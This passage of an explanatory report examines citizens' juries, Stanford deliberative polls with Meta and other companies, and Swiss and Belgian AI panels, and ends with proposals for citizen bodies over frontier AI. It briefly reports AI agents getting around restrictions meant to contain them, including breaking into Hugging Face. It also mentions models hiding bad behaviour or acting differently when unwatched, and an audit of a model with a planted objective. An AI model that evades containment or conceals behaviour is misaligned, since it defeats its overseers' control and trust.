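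The figures also describe only the system's first answer, which may be corrected before a person receives a final decision. In 1,000 cases, System A would make 250 mistakes, System B 150 and System C 50. Suppose explanations help people correct some of System A's and System B's mistakes, nobody can correct System C's, and no correct decisions are overturned. To leave as few mistakes as System C, System A would need 80% of its mistakes corrected and System B two-thirds. That is unlikely during a stroke, when doctors have to act within minutes. It is more realistic for a job application, where the applicant has time to object and knows her own record. This gives some support to the jurors' decision to treat the two cases differently, but it also shows that explanations can make final decisions more accurate.

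No short list of rules can write software or hold a conversation, so developers of the large language models of 2025 and 2026 can't simply choose an equally capable version that people can read. These models can readily write down reasons for what they do, but Rudin's worry about explanations that don't match the model applies here too. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson raised much the same objection to the notes of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's exercise with a planted objective suggests that researchers can learn something from a model's internal workings without replacing it with a simpler one, though they are still far from the full account of each decision that System A offered. Rudin's claim remains a serious challenge for systems that sort job applicants or offenders, but it is much less help with the models at the centre of current safety debates.

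### Whether the jurors could have noticed

The ICO and the Turing Institute knew that some experts considered the trade-off between accuracy and explanation artificial. They write that the jury design acknowledged this but that jurors needed a clear choice between competing priorities. They later listed the "false dichotomy" as a limitation and accepted that it might have led jurors to trust accuracy too much. Some of the practitioners they consulted had made the same criticism. Others said that companies used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost.

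The jurors did question parts of what they heard. One doubted that AI could detect something as abstract as the potential to reoffend. Another thought accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway". On kidney transplants, a juror pointed out that past records would favour patients who had been healthy enough to receive one. These perceptive criticisms of the idea that a system could be "95% accurate" in every setting required no technical training.

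Jurors would have found it much harder to discover that experts disputed the trade-off itself. Rudin's article appeared in a journal in May 2019, after the juries had met, although she had circulated an earlier version the previous November. The organisers had excluded applicants who knew the subject well. The two opposing witnesses argued about whether to prefer accuracy or explanation, and a reviewer checking whether each side got a fair hearing could easily miss an assumption that both had to accept. Jurors in South Australia's nuclear waste case could at least ask who had written the business case, but the question put to the British juries could be misleading even if nobody had a conflict of interest.

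A juror might have asked for a real example of two systems with these accuracy figures, or whether any expert rejected the choice. But it is unreasonable to rely on lay people to think of this when the organisers already know that some experts do. The organisers could have invited a witness to argue that the choice was often unnecessary. The jurors could then have said separately whether they believed the trade-off existed in each case and what they would prefer if it did. The Danish panel on environmental economics benefited from a similar witness, a sociologist who challenged the economists' discount rate.

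### The Brussels jury on electricity

A convener's assumptions can also limit a jury that has no factual dispute to settle. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) examine a jury of about 20 Brussels residents that they had helped to organise. The jury discussed a speculative AI system that would share out electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. Members ranked which kinds of household should get power first, and set out values and conditions for the system. The organisers used stories about the future and AI-generated pictures to help members imagine it.

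Pop Stefanija and Heyman ask whether this method can transform a technology or only affirm it. They find that the jury brought in people who are usually left out of AI ethics and helped them make sense of the issue. But the process also narrowed the problem, discouraged some ways of thinking about it, and risked producing the same general principles that experts tend to write. The scenario assumed that automated agents would make the decisions, so a resident who thought that elected officials should make them, or that the city should spend the money on preventing shortages, would have had to argue against the exercise itself.

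The researchers helped set the jury's question, so their criticism is partly of their own work, which makes it more credible. Their jury could still set "redlines" that designers must not cross, and strict enough conditions can amount to a refusal. The British jurors had less freedom, since they voted on three systems and had no option to keep the decision with a human.

*Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (Hintz, Dencik and colleagues, 2022) found a similar tension across public participation in decisions about data and AI. Panels often had the most direct influence when they answered a narrow policy question, but a narrow question also gave the commissioning body more power to steer them. The report cites the Manchester jury among the evidence that ordinary people can handle highly technical subjects. A narrow question about explanations was probably the right choice for a regulator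 writing guidance, but it would have been easy to add "none of these" to the ballot and let jurors explain what they wanted instead.

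## Deliberative polls and online public input on AI

A deliberative poll can measure how far evidence changes people's opinions, which the British juries could not do because they voted only once. James Fishkin, a political scientist who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the method in the 1980s. Since 2023 the lab has worked with technology companies to ask people in nine countries about AI.

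### How the method measures a change of opinion

Participants answer the same survey before and after they deliberate. In between, they read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often shift substantially between the two surveys, and participants learn a measurable amount. Opposing sides can also move closer together if the dispute is about complicated policy and not mainly about identity.

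Opinions could also shift for other reasons, such as a news story or answering the same questions twice. The lab therefore usually gives both surveys to a control group that does not deliberate. The effect of deliberation is the participants' change minus the control group's change. If support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, the effect is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points.

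The subtraction works best when organisers decide at random who deliberates, because people who volunteer for hours of discussion may react to the news differently from people who don't. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes random assignment on the lab's online platform. One of the three events it covers had no control group, so the researchers could not do the subtraction for that event.

A forum on AI glasses and similar devices provides a real example. Meta, which sells such glasses, organised it with the lab in November 2025 for 319 Americans. One proposal was that the glasses should process the wearer's surroundings all the time and decide for themselves when to record. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published these results:

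| Response | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% | +18.0 |
| In the middle | 13.8% | 7.4% | −6.4 |
| Support | 18.2% | 16.0% | −2.2 |
| Don't know or no answer | 13.3% | 3.9% | −9.4 |

Opposition rose sharply, but support barely fell. Judging by the totals, most of the new opponents had been undecided before deliberation. The average rating fell from 3.115 to 2.352 on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 10.

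Calculating the effect of deliberation also requires the control group's change. The control group answered both surveys, but the lab's report compares the two groups only before the event. If the control group's average fell by 0.2 over the same period, the effect of deliberation would be −0.763 − (−0.2) = −0.563. If it stayed the same, the effect would be −0.763. The lab's report on an earlier Meta forum (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) has a chapter comparing the changes in both groups.

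Comparing only the final scores would be a poor substitute. Another proposal was that the AI assistant should decide how people can use the glasses at work or school. Participants' average rating rose from 2.57 to 2.79, a change small enough to be chance, while the control group started at 3.35. If the control group had stayed there, comparing the final scores would make it look as if deliberation had reduced support by 0.56, even though participants' average rating had risen slightly.

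Even a complete calculation shows only that deliberation changed opinions. If the briefing materials contain a mistake, many participants may come to believe it, and the poll will record a large and statistically convincing effect.

### Meta's forums

Meta's first large forum with the lab, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. In October 2023 the company asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States which principles should guide how generative AI chatbots deal with users. Democracy Technologies, a news site on digital participation, reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had written of a "need to find ways to bring people into the process" of setting limits on AI.

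The 2024 forum involved around 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 more in control groups, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Participants discussed how proactive and humanlike AI agents should be. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reported that they were happy for agents to remember earlier conversations as long as users had control and knew what was happening.

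The 2025 forum on AI glasses produced clearer evidence of changing opinions. Of the 33 attitude questions for which the lab published a before-and-after test, 16 showed a statistically significant change, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The largest change was in support for workplaces and schools setting their own rules for AI glasses, which rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. Opposition to having no rules in public places also rose, from 47.9% to 64.5%.

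Participants learned definitions much better than they learned how AI works. The share who could correctly describe "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems, rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. Correct answers about how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47.2%, and correct answers about what kind of data large language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13.4%.

The last question may have been flawed, since people guessing among four options would get 25% right. But the general pattern should concern anyone who wants to use a similar poll to assess alignment evidence. Someone who doesn't know how a model learns will find it hard to see why training might teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The forum was not designed to teach this, and a longer one might do better.

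### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents

In the same month, the lab ran a separate forum with several companies. Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal joined first, followed by DoorDash and Microsoft. At the forum, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents that can book, buy or negotiate on a user's behalf.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names those who checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, but not who wrote them. The reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into AI; the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group; and academics from two Indian institutions. Some reviewers also answered participants' questions as experts.

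Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess.

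The Stanford and Meta announcements don't include percentages for these findings, so it is unclear which opinions changed most. The main change they describe is that participants became more open to risky uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to get approval before completing an action.

A Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) survey of more than a thousand people had produced nearly the same result without any deliberation. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten respondents preferred systems that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. The results may agree because people hold this preference firmly and need little information to express it. The design may also explain part of the agreement, because CIP's findings fed into the forum.

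The companies quoted in Stanford's announcement promised no specific changes. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of the company's "key focus areas" of security, privacy and safeguards. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, said the forum reinforced how companies and researchers could work together. These statements endorse what the companies were already doing, and a forum has little influence if it can only confirm existing priorities. The lab said more companies would join another forum later in 2026.

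### The National Deliberation on AI Policies

In October 2025, in its other large exercise that autumn, the lab consulted 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI act. It compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, respectively. The act deals with algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not with chatbots or agents.

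According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's project summary, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing; consumers' rights; and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use AI. The summary does not include the names of the briefing materials' authors or reviewers, or results for individual questions. The lab published the briefing materials and final report separately.

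The control groups make the design stronger than a before-and-after survey, but the Colorado sample is small. A percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with about 7 points for 202 people. The Colorado results could therefore show a large change of opinion but probably not a modest one. This matters because the state's legislators had the most obvious use for the results.

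Any effect on policy is hard to trace. In March 2026 a working group made recommendations on how to implement the Colorado act. The act's sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, said he wanted consumers to have access to a decision about them and "an opportunity to correct" (Birkeland, 2026, *AI policy group makes recommendations*). The poll covered consumers' rights too, but Rodriguez had championed the act well before the poll. The lab and the Hoover Institution also held a symposium on public attitudes to AI in December 2025, which two members of Congress attended, according to Hoover. This may have given them a chance to hear what the public thinks, but attendance is very weak evidence of influence.

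### Public input with little expert testimony

Some AI companies have collected public opinion more cheaply, without requiring people to spend hours with experts. In 2023 CIP worked with Anthropic, which trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles for how they should behave. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles on an online platform and voted on each other's proposals. They didn't hear witnesses or have to reach agreement through discussion.

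The two organisations turned the most widely supported proposals into a public constitution and reported that about half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own version. Anthropic then trained one research model on each constitution. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic chose and ran these tests, and the people who had written the principles did not judge whether the model followed them.

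The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's Claude 3 models. In 2024 the company added a principle from it, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the models' constitution. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, written mainly by its own staff. CIP continued to survey people in many countries about AI through its Global Dialogues, which include the survey on AI agents.

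OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these projects. Members of the public answered questions online, and software picked out statements that appealed to people who otherwise disagreed. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, turned these statements into draft rules. Experts and the public then revised the draft before a final vote.

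The team used this process to write rules on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. It could take about two weeks and cost around $10,000 with more than 1,500 participants, and the resulting rules had 75% to 81% support. High support for rules on vaccine information does not show that the rules lead to accurate answers. The experts helped with accuracy by commenting on the draft, but participants had much less opportunity to cross-examine them than members of a citizens' jury would.

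The programme's clearest result was further work on public input at OpenAI, which set up a team to collect it. In August 2025 the company published a survey of about 1,000 people from around the world. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages as a result, though it kept the final say over which changes to make.

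### Whether anyone asked about the evidence

These exercises rarely touched on alignment evidence, as the wording of their questions shows. In the AI glasses forum, nearly all the proposals were about what the glasses should do or who should make the rules. For example, participants considered whether the glasses should ask permission before recording, but did not examine any test of whether the glasses reliably do so.

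The exceptions are minor. Participants predicted whether AI glasses would help them in daily life and at work, which is a factual question, but about usefulness. The quiz on how AI works also had right and wrong answers, but it tested participants' knowledge, not a company's claims.

Both guiding questions of the Industry-Wide Forum were about how people want to use agents and what they value in them. The public constitution and the rules that Konya and colleagues developed were also about desired behaviour. The National Deliberation may have come closest to considering evidence when participants discussed developers' legal responsibilities, since the Colorado act as passed required companies to assess and document the risks of their systems. But people can have views on what a company should have to prove without judging whether it has proved it.

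This gap matters because many of the public's preferences depend on safeguards working. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum accepted riskier uses of agents on condition that a person approved important actions. Some months later, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to contain them. Someone who would trust an agent with her savings if it needed her approval might change her mind on learning that it could get around that requirement.

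CIP is developing evaluations that would partly fill the gap by testing whether agents act in line with the preferences people express in its surveys. It is sensible to have the public set the standard and researchers do the testing, but outsiders would still need some reason to believe the results.

Organisers of deliberative polls could also ask participants directly about evidence. For example, participants could learn that an agent had asked for permission in 98 of 100 tests, hear experts argue about whether it had recognised that it was being tested, and then say how confident they were that it would ask in real use. Organisers could separately ask what failure rate participants would accept from an agent handling their money, to distinguish how they read the evidence from how much risk they would tolerate.

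### When a company sponsors the process

AI companies want to know what the public thinks, but they also benefit from appearing to have listened. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's launch announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, says the forum would "improve product market fit" and "help build trust and legitimacy with users". These aims are compatible with honest research, but a company that mainly wants to know how to make agents acceptable to customers has little reason to ask whether it should delay selling them.

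The glasses forum shows how this can limit the questions. Participants could reject constant recording, and did by a large margin. For two sets of proposals, they also had to imagine a future in which many people wear AI glasses. No proposal addressed whether companies should sell the glasses at all. Like the Brussels jury on electricity, participants had a lot of freedom to set conditions but little to question the premise.

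*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) raises a wider concern about who funds research on AI and democracy. Companies facing the charge that AI threatens democracy have paid for many of the projects, and evidence that AI can improve democratic decisions helps to counter that charge. In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) count Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have commissioned such projects. This funding does not invalidate the results, but the companies have a reason to prefer projects that make the technology look useful.

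In all ten national samples from Meta's AI forums from 2023 to 2025, more people believed that AI had a positive effect on their lives after deliberating than before. The increases ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. There is some reason to be suspicious of these figures, because they favor a company that sells AI and the lab's table has no control groups for comparison.

But there are also innocent explanations. People who know little about a technology may overestimate its dangers, and the British jurors also became less worried as they learned more. The effect was small compared with the change in American opinion over time. In 2025, 47.2% of American participants were positive after deliberating, down from 49.8% before the 2023 forum began. Participants in the glasses forum also moved towards stricter rules, so deliberating clearly did not make them uncritical.

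As safeguards, the lab recruits representative samples, has outsiders review the briefings, invites experts with competing views and publishes reports. The online platform automatically shares out speaking time, which prevents a few people from dominating. Still, 20% of participants in the glasses forum agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. This doesn't prove that it did, but the possibility deserves investigation because the same software runs every discussion.

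Some of these safeguards overlap too much. In the glasses forum, the advisory committee that approved the briefing materials also provided many of the experts, so participants would probably not have heard from either the materials or the experts about anything the whole committee had overlooked. CIP advised the Industry-Wide Forum, contributed survey findings to it and then helped to review its briefings. A reviewer is less likely to notice a weakness in a project that it helped to shape, though CIP's contribution may have been excellent.

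Reviewers also have limited power over the agenda. They can insist on a fairer account of the arguments for and against a proposal, but this doesn't help if the most important question is missing. A better safeguard would be to let people outside the companies add questions, and let participants add more after hearing the experts. The sponsors could also promise in advance to publish a reply to each main finding, with reasons for any they reject.

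Aviv Ovadya, who saw Meta's process from the inside, was excited by it because he thought it proved that deliberation across many countries could work. In an essay excerpted by The Living Library, he argued that a truly democratic version would need to give participants more power and be more open to public view. Ovadya advised OpenAI on its grants and co-wrote Konya and colleagues' study, so he is not hostile to company-funded experiments. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* reports that the political theorist Hélène Landemore wants to build on such consultations with a deliberative process lasting several years.

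## The Swiss citizens' assembly on AI and similar panels

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. EPFL's AI Center organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and funded it together with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association that specialises in panels chosen by lot, designed the process and ran the sessions.

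Members could raise any aspect of AI. In a survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the assembly's proposals mentions this risk.

### How the organisers chose 40 people

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, according to the final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Recipients, who had to be at least 16, were invited by letter to answer a questionnaire about AI and say whether they were free for all four days. The organisers then drew members from the volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political position.

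| Stage | People | With higher education | On the political right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for the assembly | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The last column shows what share of those who answered the question placed themselves between 8 and 10 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right).

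Because of the adjustment, 15 of the 40 members had higher education, rather than the 20 or so expected if they had been as highly educated as the volunteers. But the adjustment could not correct for traits the organisers left out. They suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they knew little about AI, and a less educated volunteer may still be unusually interested in technology.

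The organisers also don't appear to have balanced the group by opinion of AI, although they had the data. In the survey, 37% of respondents felt positive about AI's impact on society, 31% felt negative and 30% were neutral. Members of the British juries of 2019 were selected to match the public's level of comfort with automated decisions. Without a similar step, or figures for the members' initial views, outsiders can't tell whether the 40 members were as worried about AI as the 734 respondents.

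### The four days and the speakers

On the first day, members discussed how they used AI and agreed rules for their conversations. Professor Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, then explained AI's history, how it works, and the data, computing power and energy it needs. He also covered open models and Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. Members ended the day by drafting messages for the report's preamble, before hearing the rest of the evidence.

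Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an organisation that promotes scientific and technical expertise in Swiss politics. Members questioned the speakers and then held workshops to identify the most important issues. By the evening, after a preference vote, they had eight clusters of issues.

Two weeks later, the assembly reduced the eight clusters to five issues by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. Five groups each took one issue and wrote objectives for it. On the last day they drafted proposals, which the whole assembly debated, edited on a large screen and, where necessary, put to a vote. The organisers count 20 proposals, though the published list numbers only 19.

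The organisers do not report how long each speaker had. All the expert sessions they describe took place on the first two days, alongside exercises and workshops, so the sessions probably took up only a few hours in total. None of the four named speakers comes from an AI company or tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. There may have been other speakers, because the report introduces the second day's experts with the word "notably". Members of Danish panels chose their own witnesses, but the report describes no such stage in the Swiss assembly.

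Salathé, the main technical speaker, came from the centre that organised the assembly. He was well qualified, and nothing suggests that he misled anyone. But the centre has an interest in public support for AI research, and one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and development. The proposal lists EPFL first among its examples and mentions Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to develop.

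Members may have wanted this anyway. In the survey, 57% of respondents highly trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The organisers could have removed most of the doubt by inviting a technical speaker from elsewhere, preferably one who disagreed with Salathé about something important.

### What happened to the fear of losing control

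The survey also asked people to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. The table compares their choices with the issues the assembly took up.

| Priority in the survey | Share of all choices | Treatment by the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 36.4% | Part of an issue on responsible practices |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 21.8% | Parts of two issues |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 21.3% | No proposal names it |
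| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | 9.1% | An issue of its own, with four proposals |
| Economic considerations | 6.2% | Funding for research and development |
| Equitable access | 5.2% | Part of an issue on access and education |

Respondents chose preventing uncontrolled AI more than twice as often as preventing unemployment. *AI, good servant, bad master*, an EPFL AI Center news article about the assembly, reports that 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled AI. But the assembly wrote four proposals on work, including a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and none on keeping control of AI systems.

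The preamble comes closest to the subject, calling for "limiting the autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems" and for a relationship of control instead of dependence. The concern is mainly that people will hand their decisions over to AI. A system that evades its operators is a different problem. Nobody chose to let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, for example. The preamble also has less authority than the proposals. The organisers describe it as a summary of members' spontaneous remarks, whereas members approved the exact wording of the proposals in the French report, also from the EPFL AI Center.

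One proposal, under an issue about responsible use, data protection and the reliability of online tools, asks for legislation and an independent body to check "ethical compliance" and good practice. Such a body could test whether AI systems behave differently when nothing indicates that they are being watched, but the proposal doesn't call for this. EPFL AI Center's web page *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents "meaningful human control" as a central theme of the proposals. It is a central theme of the preamble, but none of the proposals mentions human control of AI.

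The gap between the survey and the proposals may exist because members were less worried than the survey respondents. If members had answered in the same proportions, about 25 of the 40 would have been very or extremely concerned about uncontrollable AI, but the organisers did not publish the members' answers separately. People may also express concern about a risk when a questionnaire lists it, even if they would never have raised it themselves.

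The briefing probably contributed, since research capacity, Swiss projects and data security all came up in the speakers' presentations and again in the proposals. Members who feared losing control of AI apparently had no specialist witness to help them turn that fear into a practical demand, such as compulsory testing before release. The evidence for this is circumstantial, because the report gives only the main topics of each talk, and Salathé may have discussed the risk when answering questions.

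Because the format was open, members could leave out loss of control without giving a view on it, so the lack of a proposal does not mean that they considered the risk small. But the format doesn't explain why their proposals covered copyright and sports clubs and not this risk.

The voting may partly explain that. A risk that is most members' third or fourth biggest worry can lose to subjects that smaller groups put first. The organisers don't list the original eight clusters or identify the one that members dropped. If they published the list, outsiders could see whether members had discussed loss of control and given it low priority, or had never raised it.

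The assembly's national focus is a weaker explanation. Members were advising Swiss society and politicians, and they may have thought that Switzerland could do little about the most advanced models because companies develop them abroad. But copyright raises the same problem, and on that issue members asked for an international legal framework as well as a national one.

### What the exit survey can show

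At the end, 39 members completed a questionnaire. They rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11, that of Demoscan and the University of Geneva at 9.4, and that of the facilitators at 10.1. Satisfaction with the final report averaged 10.4, with no negative ratings. On average, members reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change.

The neutrality ratings are good evidence that members felt fairly treated, but much weaker evidence that the briefing was balanced, because members may not know what the organisers left out. The British jurors of 2019 faced the same problem.

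The statistical test indicates that the change of opinion was unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not identify the cause. Members may have responded to good arguments, a favourable presentation or news between the two weekends, or they may have wanted to be polite to their hosts. The organisers could have used the 137 volunteers who did not take part as a control group, by asking them the same questions before and after the assembly and adjusting the comparison for the uneven chances of selection.

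The assembly's influence is also uncertain. The organisers, not a public authority, commissioned it, and they do not mention any promise of an official reply. They offered the proposals as a basis for academic and political discussion, and Salathé suggested extending the process to all of Switzerland.

### The Belgian panel of 2024

Belgium's foreign ministry convened a panel on AI while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The Belgian Presidency (2024), in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, reports that the organisers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and chose 60 members, who met over three weekends between February and April. The organisers aimed half the letters at people in less favourable socioeconomic circumstances, who volunteer less often.

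The ministry asked members how they viewed the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. It wanted a general vision, so members didn't have to decide whether any particular system was safe enough.

Members first saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields such as health, defence and the media. Experts then answered their questions, and members chose the themes of later sessions. This gave them more control over the agenda than many panels have. However, the organisers "deliberately excluded" a technical account of how AI works, because they considered the expertise of citizens on such a panel to be "social and human, not technological".

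That choice may be defensible for a discussion about the kind of society people want, but it would make alignment evidence very difficult to assess. The members also seem to have wanted more technical knowledge, since they wrote that it is essential to understand where an AI system's data come from and how developers train it.

On safety, members wanted people to remain involved throughout important decisions, especially in medicine and defence. They proposed that the EU should be able to inspect training data and force companies to withdraw systems that break European rules. They also wanted the EU's AI Act to treat deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) as a high risk. Some of their factual claims are doubtful. For example, the health section describes AI as "less error-prone when determining results", and the defence section suggests that a military system might choose not to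 enter a conflict because it is rational and has no emotions. A witness familiar with evaluations could have challenged both claims.

Attitudes to AI became more favourable, as they did in Switzerland. On a five-point scale, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers concluded that the figures "clearly confirm the transformative nature of citizen panels", but they report no control group. The members' text warns of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions, even though their average agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The members may have considered these risks unlikely but worth preparing for, or the survey may not have fully captured their views.

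Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, are much more critical. They attended every session and argue that the panel made existing policy, and the large technology companies that had lobbied over it, appear to have public support. "Citizenwashing" is their term for a process that creates the illusion of acting for citizens without seriously considering what they say. They say the organisers treated AI development as inevitable and stressed that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. They add that experts mostly presented AI's potential positively, with deepfakes a notable exception.

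Their criticism of the framing is persuasive, since none of the three questions was about whether some kinds of AI should be developed at all. The point about deepfakes also supports the idea that briefings shape proposals, because members made one of their clearest demands for stricter regulation after experts had described the dangers of deepfakes. However, deepfakes worry many people who have never sat on a panel, so members may already have been concerned.

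The charge that the outcome served large technology companies is less convincing. The panel called monopolies in AI unsustainable, suggested taxing profits from the use of AI, and criticised the AI Act's treatment of deepfakes. Petit and Oleart are right that members also wanted more investment in European AI, but people can want that without being manipulated. Petit and Oleart acknowledge that their interpretation is partly subjective and that they could follow only the French-speaking working groups.

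The Belgian organisers ran a small test during the panel, using AI software to transcribe and summarise some of the discussions. They reported that laptop recordings were unreliable, but that professional microphones gave excellent results and the summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes. Petit and Oleart, however, mention the test only briefly and call it unsuccessful. Judging the accuracy of the summaries would have been a good exercise for the members, who had taken part in the discussions. The organisers appear to have told them about the test without asking them to assess it.

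The panel met too late to influence the AI Act, because the EU's institutions had agreed on it in December 2023. The ministry hoped instead to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029. The organisers scheduled a ceremony for 25 May at which the Belgian government, European institutions, businesses and civil society groups would respond. Because the organisers had asked for a vision instead of specific recommendations, officials could more easily welcome the result without committing to anything.

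### The British and European panels

In 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public for Britain's People's Panel on AI. The panel followed and responded to the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Among other things, the members asked for an international body to govern AI that would include citizens. The panel's mandate came from campaigners, so the government had no obligation to answer. Conference talks can also be a poor substitute for testimony, because organisers choose speakers to interest an audience rather than to help a panel test a claim.

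The European Commission has more power to act on a panel's advice, and has run a series of panels with members from across the EU. A 2023 panel considered virtual worlds. Petit and Oleart report that its organisers showed members a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without a critical view. In another session, experts and an improvised comedy troupe took turns answering members' questions. During the final session, one member was still asking what the metaverse was. The Commission's later policy paper acknowledged the panel but used its recommendations mainly to support arguments the Commission was already making.

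The Brussels Times reports that the Commission's more recent European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 people from all 27 member states for three sessions and made 23 recommendations. AI was one of many topics, alongside political transparency, social media, education, inequality and preparation for crises. The recommendations on technology concerned reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy, which relate more to what people see online than to whether an AI system follows instructions.

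The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work on democratic resilience and build on the European Democracy Shield, which it had presented in November 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president who received them, said they "reinforce our commitment" to democratic trust and safer online spaces. Her statement mostly endorses existing plans, as did the companies' comments on the forum on AI agents.

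### Whether any panel has judged alignment evidence

The Swiss and Belgian organisers describe no session in which members examined an evaluation, a safety case or an incident report. It is unclear whether the British or European panel saw any such evidence, or whether a panel elsewhere has. The British juries of 2019 saw accuracy figures for three AI systems, but the organisers had invented both the systems and the figures.

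There was less alignment research when the Belgian panel met. By the time the Swiss assembly met, researchers had published Anthropic's audit of a model with a planted objective and the experiment on training o3 against deception. A specialist could have explained the o3 result to the members, including the doubt about how much the model's awareness of being tested had contributed to it. Members could then have said how far the result reassured them and what further evidence they would want before trusting such a system.

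## Proposals for citizens' bodies with a say over frontier AI

The Swiss and Belgian panels could offer only general advice, and nobody asked them about a particular AI system. Some writers want citizens to have a more definite say over the most advanced, or "frontier", systems. The idea goes back at least to a 2023 article in Fortune, in which the political theorist Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang called for combining online participation with panels chosen by lot. Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs. In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a worldwide consultation in three stages. A month later, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* called for a global citizens' assembly on how fast companies develop AI.

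Frazier (2026) proposes a narrower role for citizens in the United States in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would choose among constitutions for AI models, like the one Anthropic wrote for Claude, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the council's choices. Connected by Data, the group behind Britain's People's Panel on AI, has suggested a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports as an option.

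The table compares the four. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

| Proposal | Task | Members | Evidence | Power | Convener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang: global assembly | Act as a witness to a slowdown that rivals can believe | A group that reflects humanity's diversity | Findings of evaluators inside AI companies | Reassures rivals without coercing them | Independent of AI companies and national governments |
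| Landemore: three-stage consultation | Write a global constitution for AI | Users of AI platforms, then online groups, then citizens' assemblies | Participants' views and reasons, which AI models help to summarise | Moral and political weight | AI companies at first, the UN for the final assembly |
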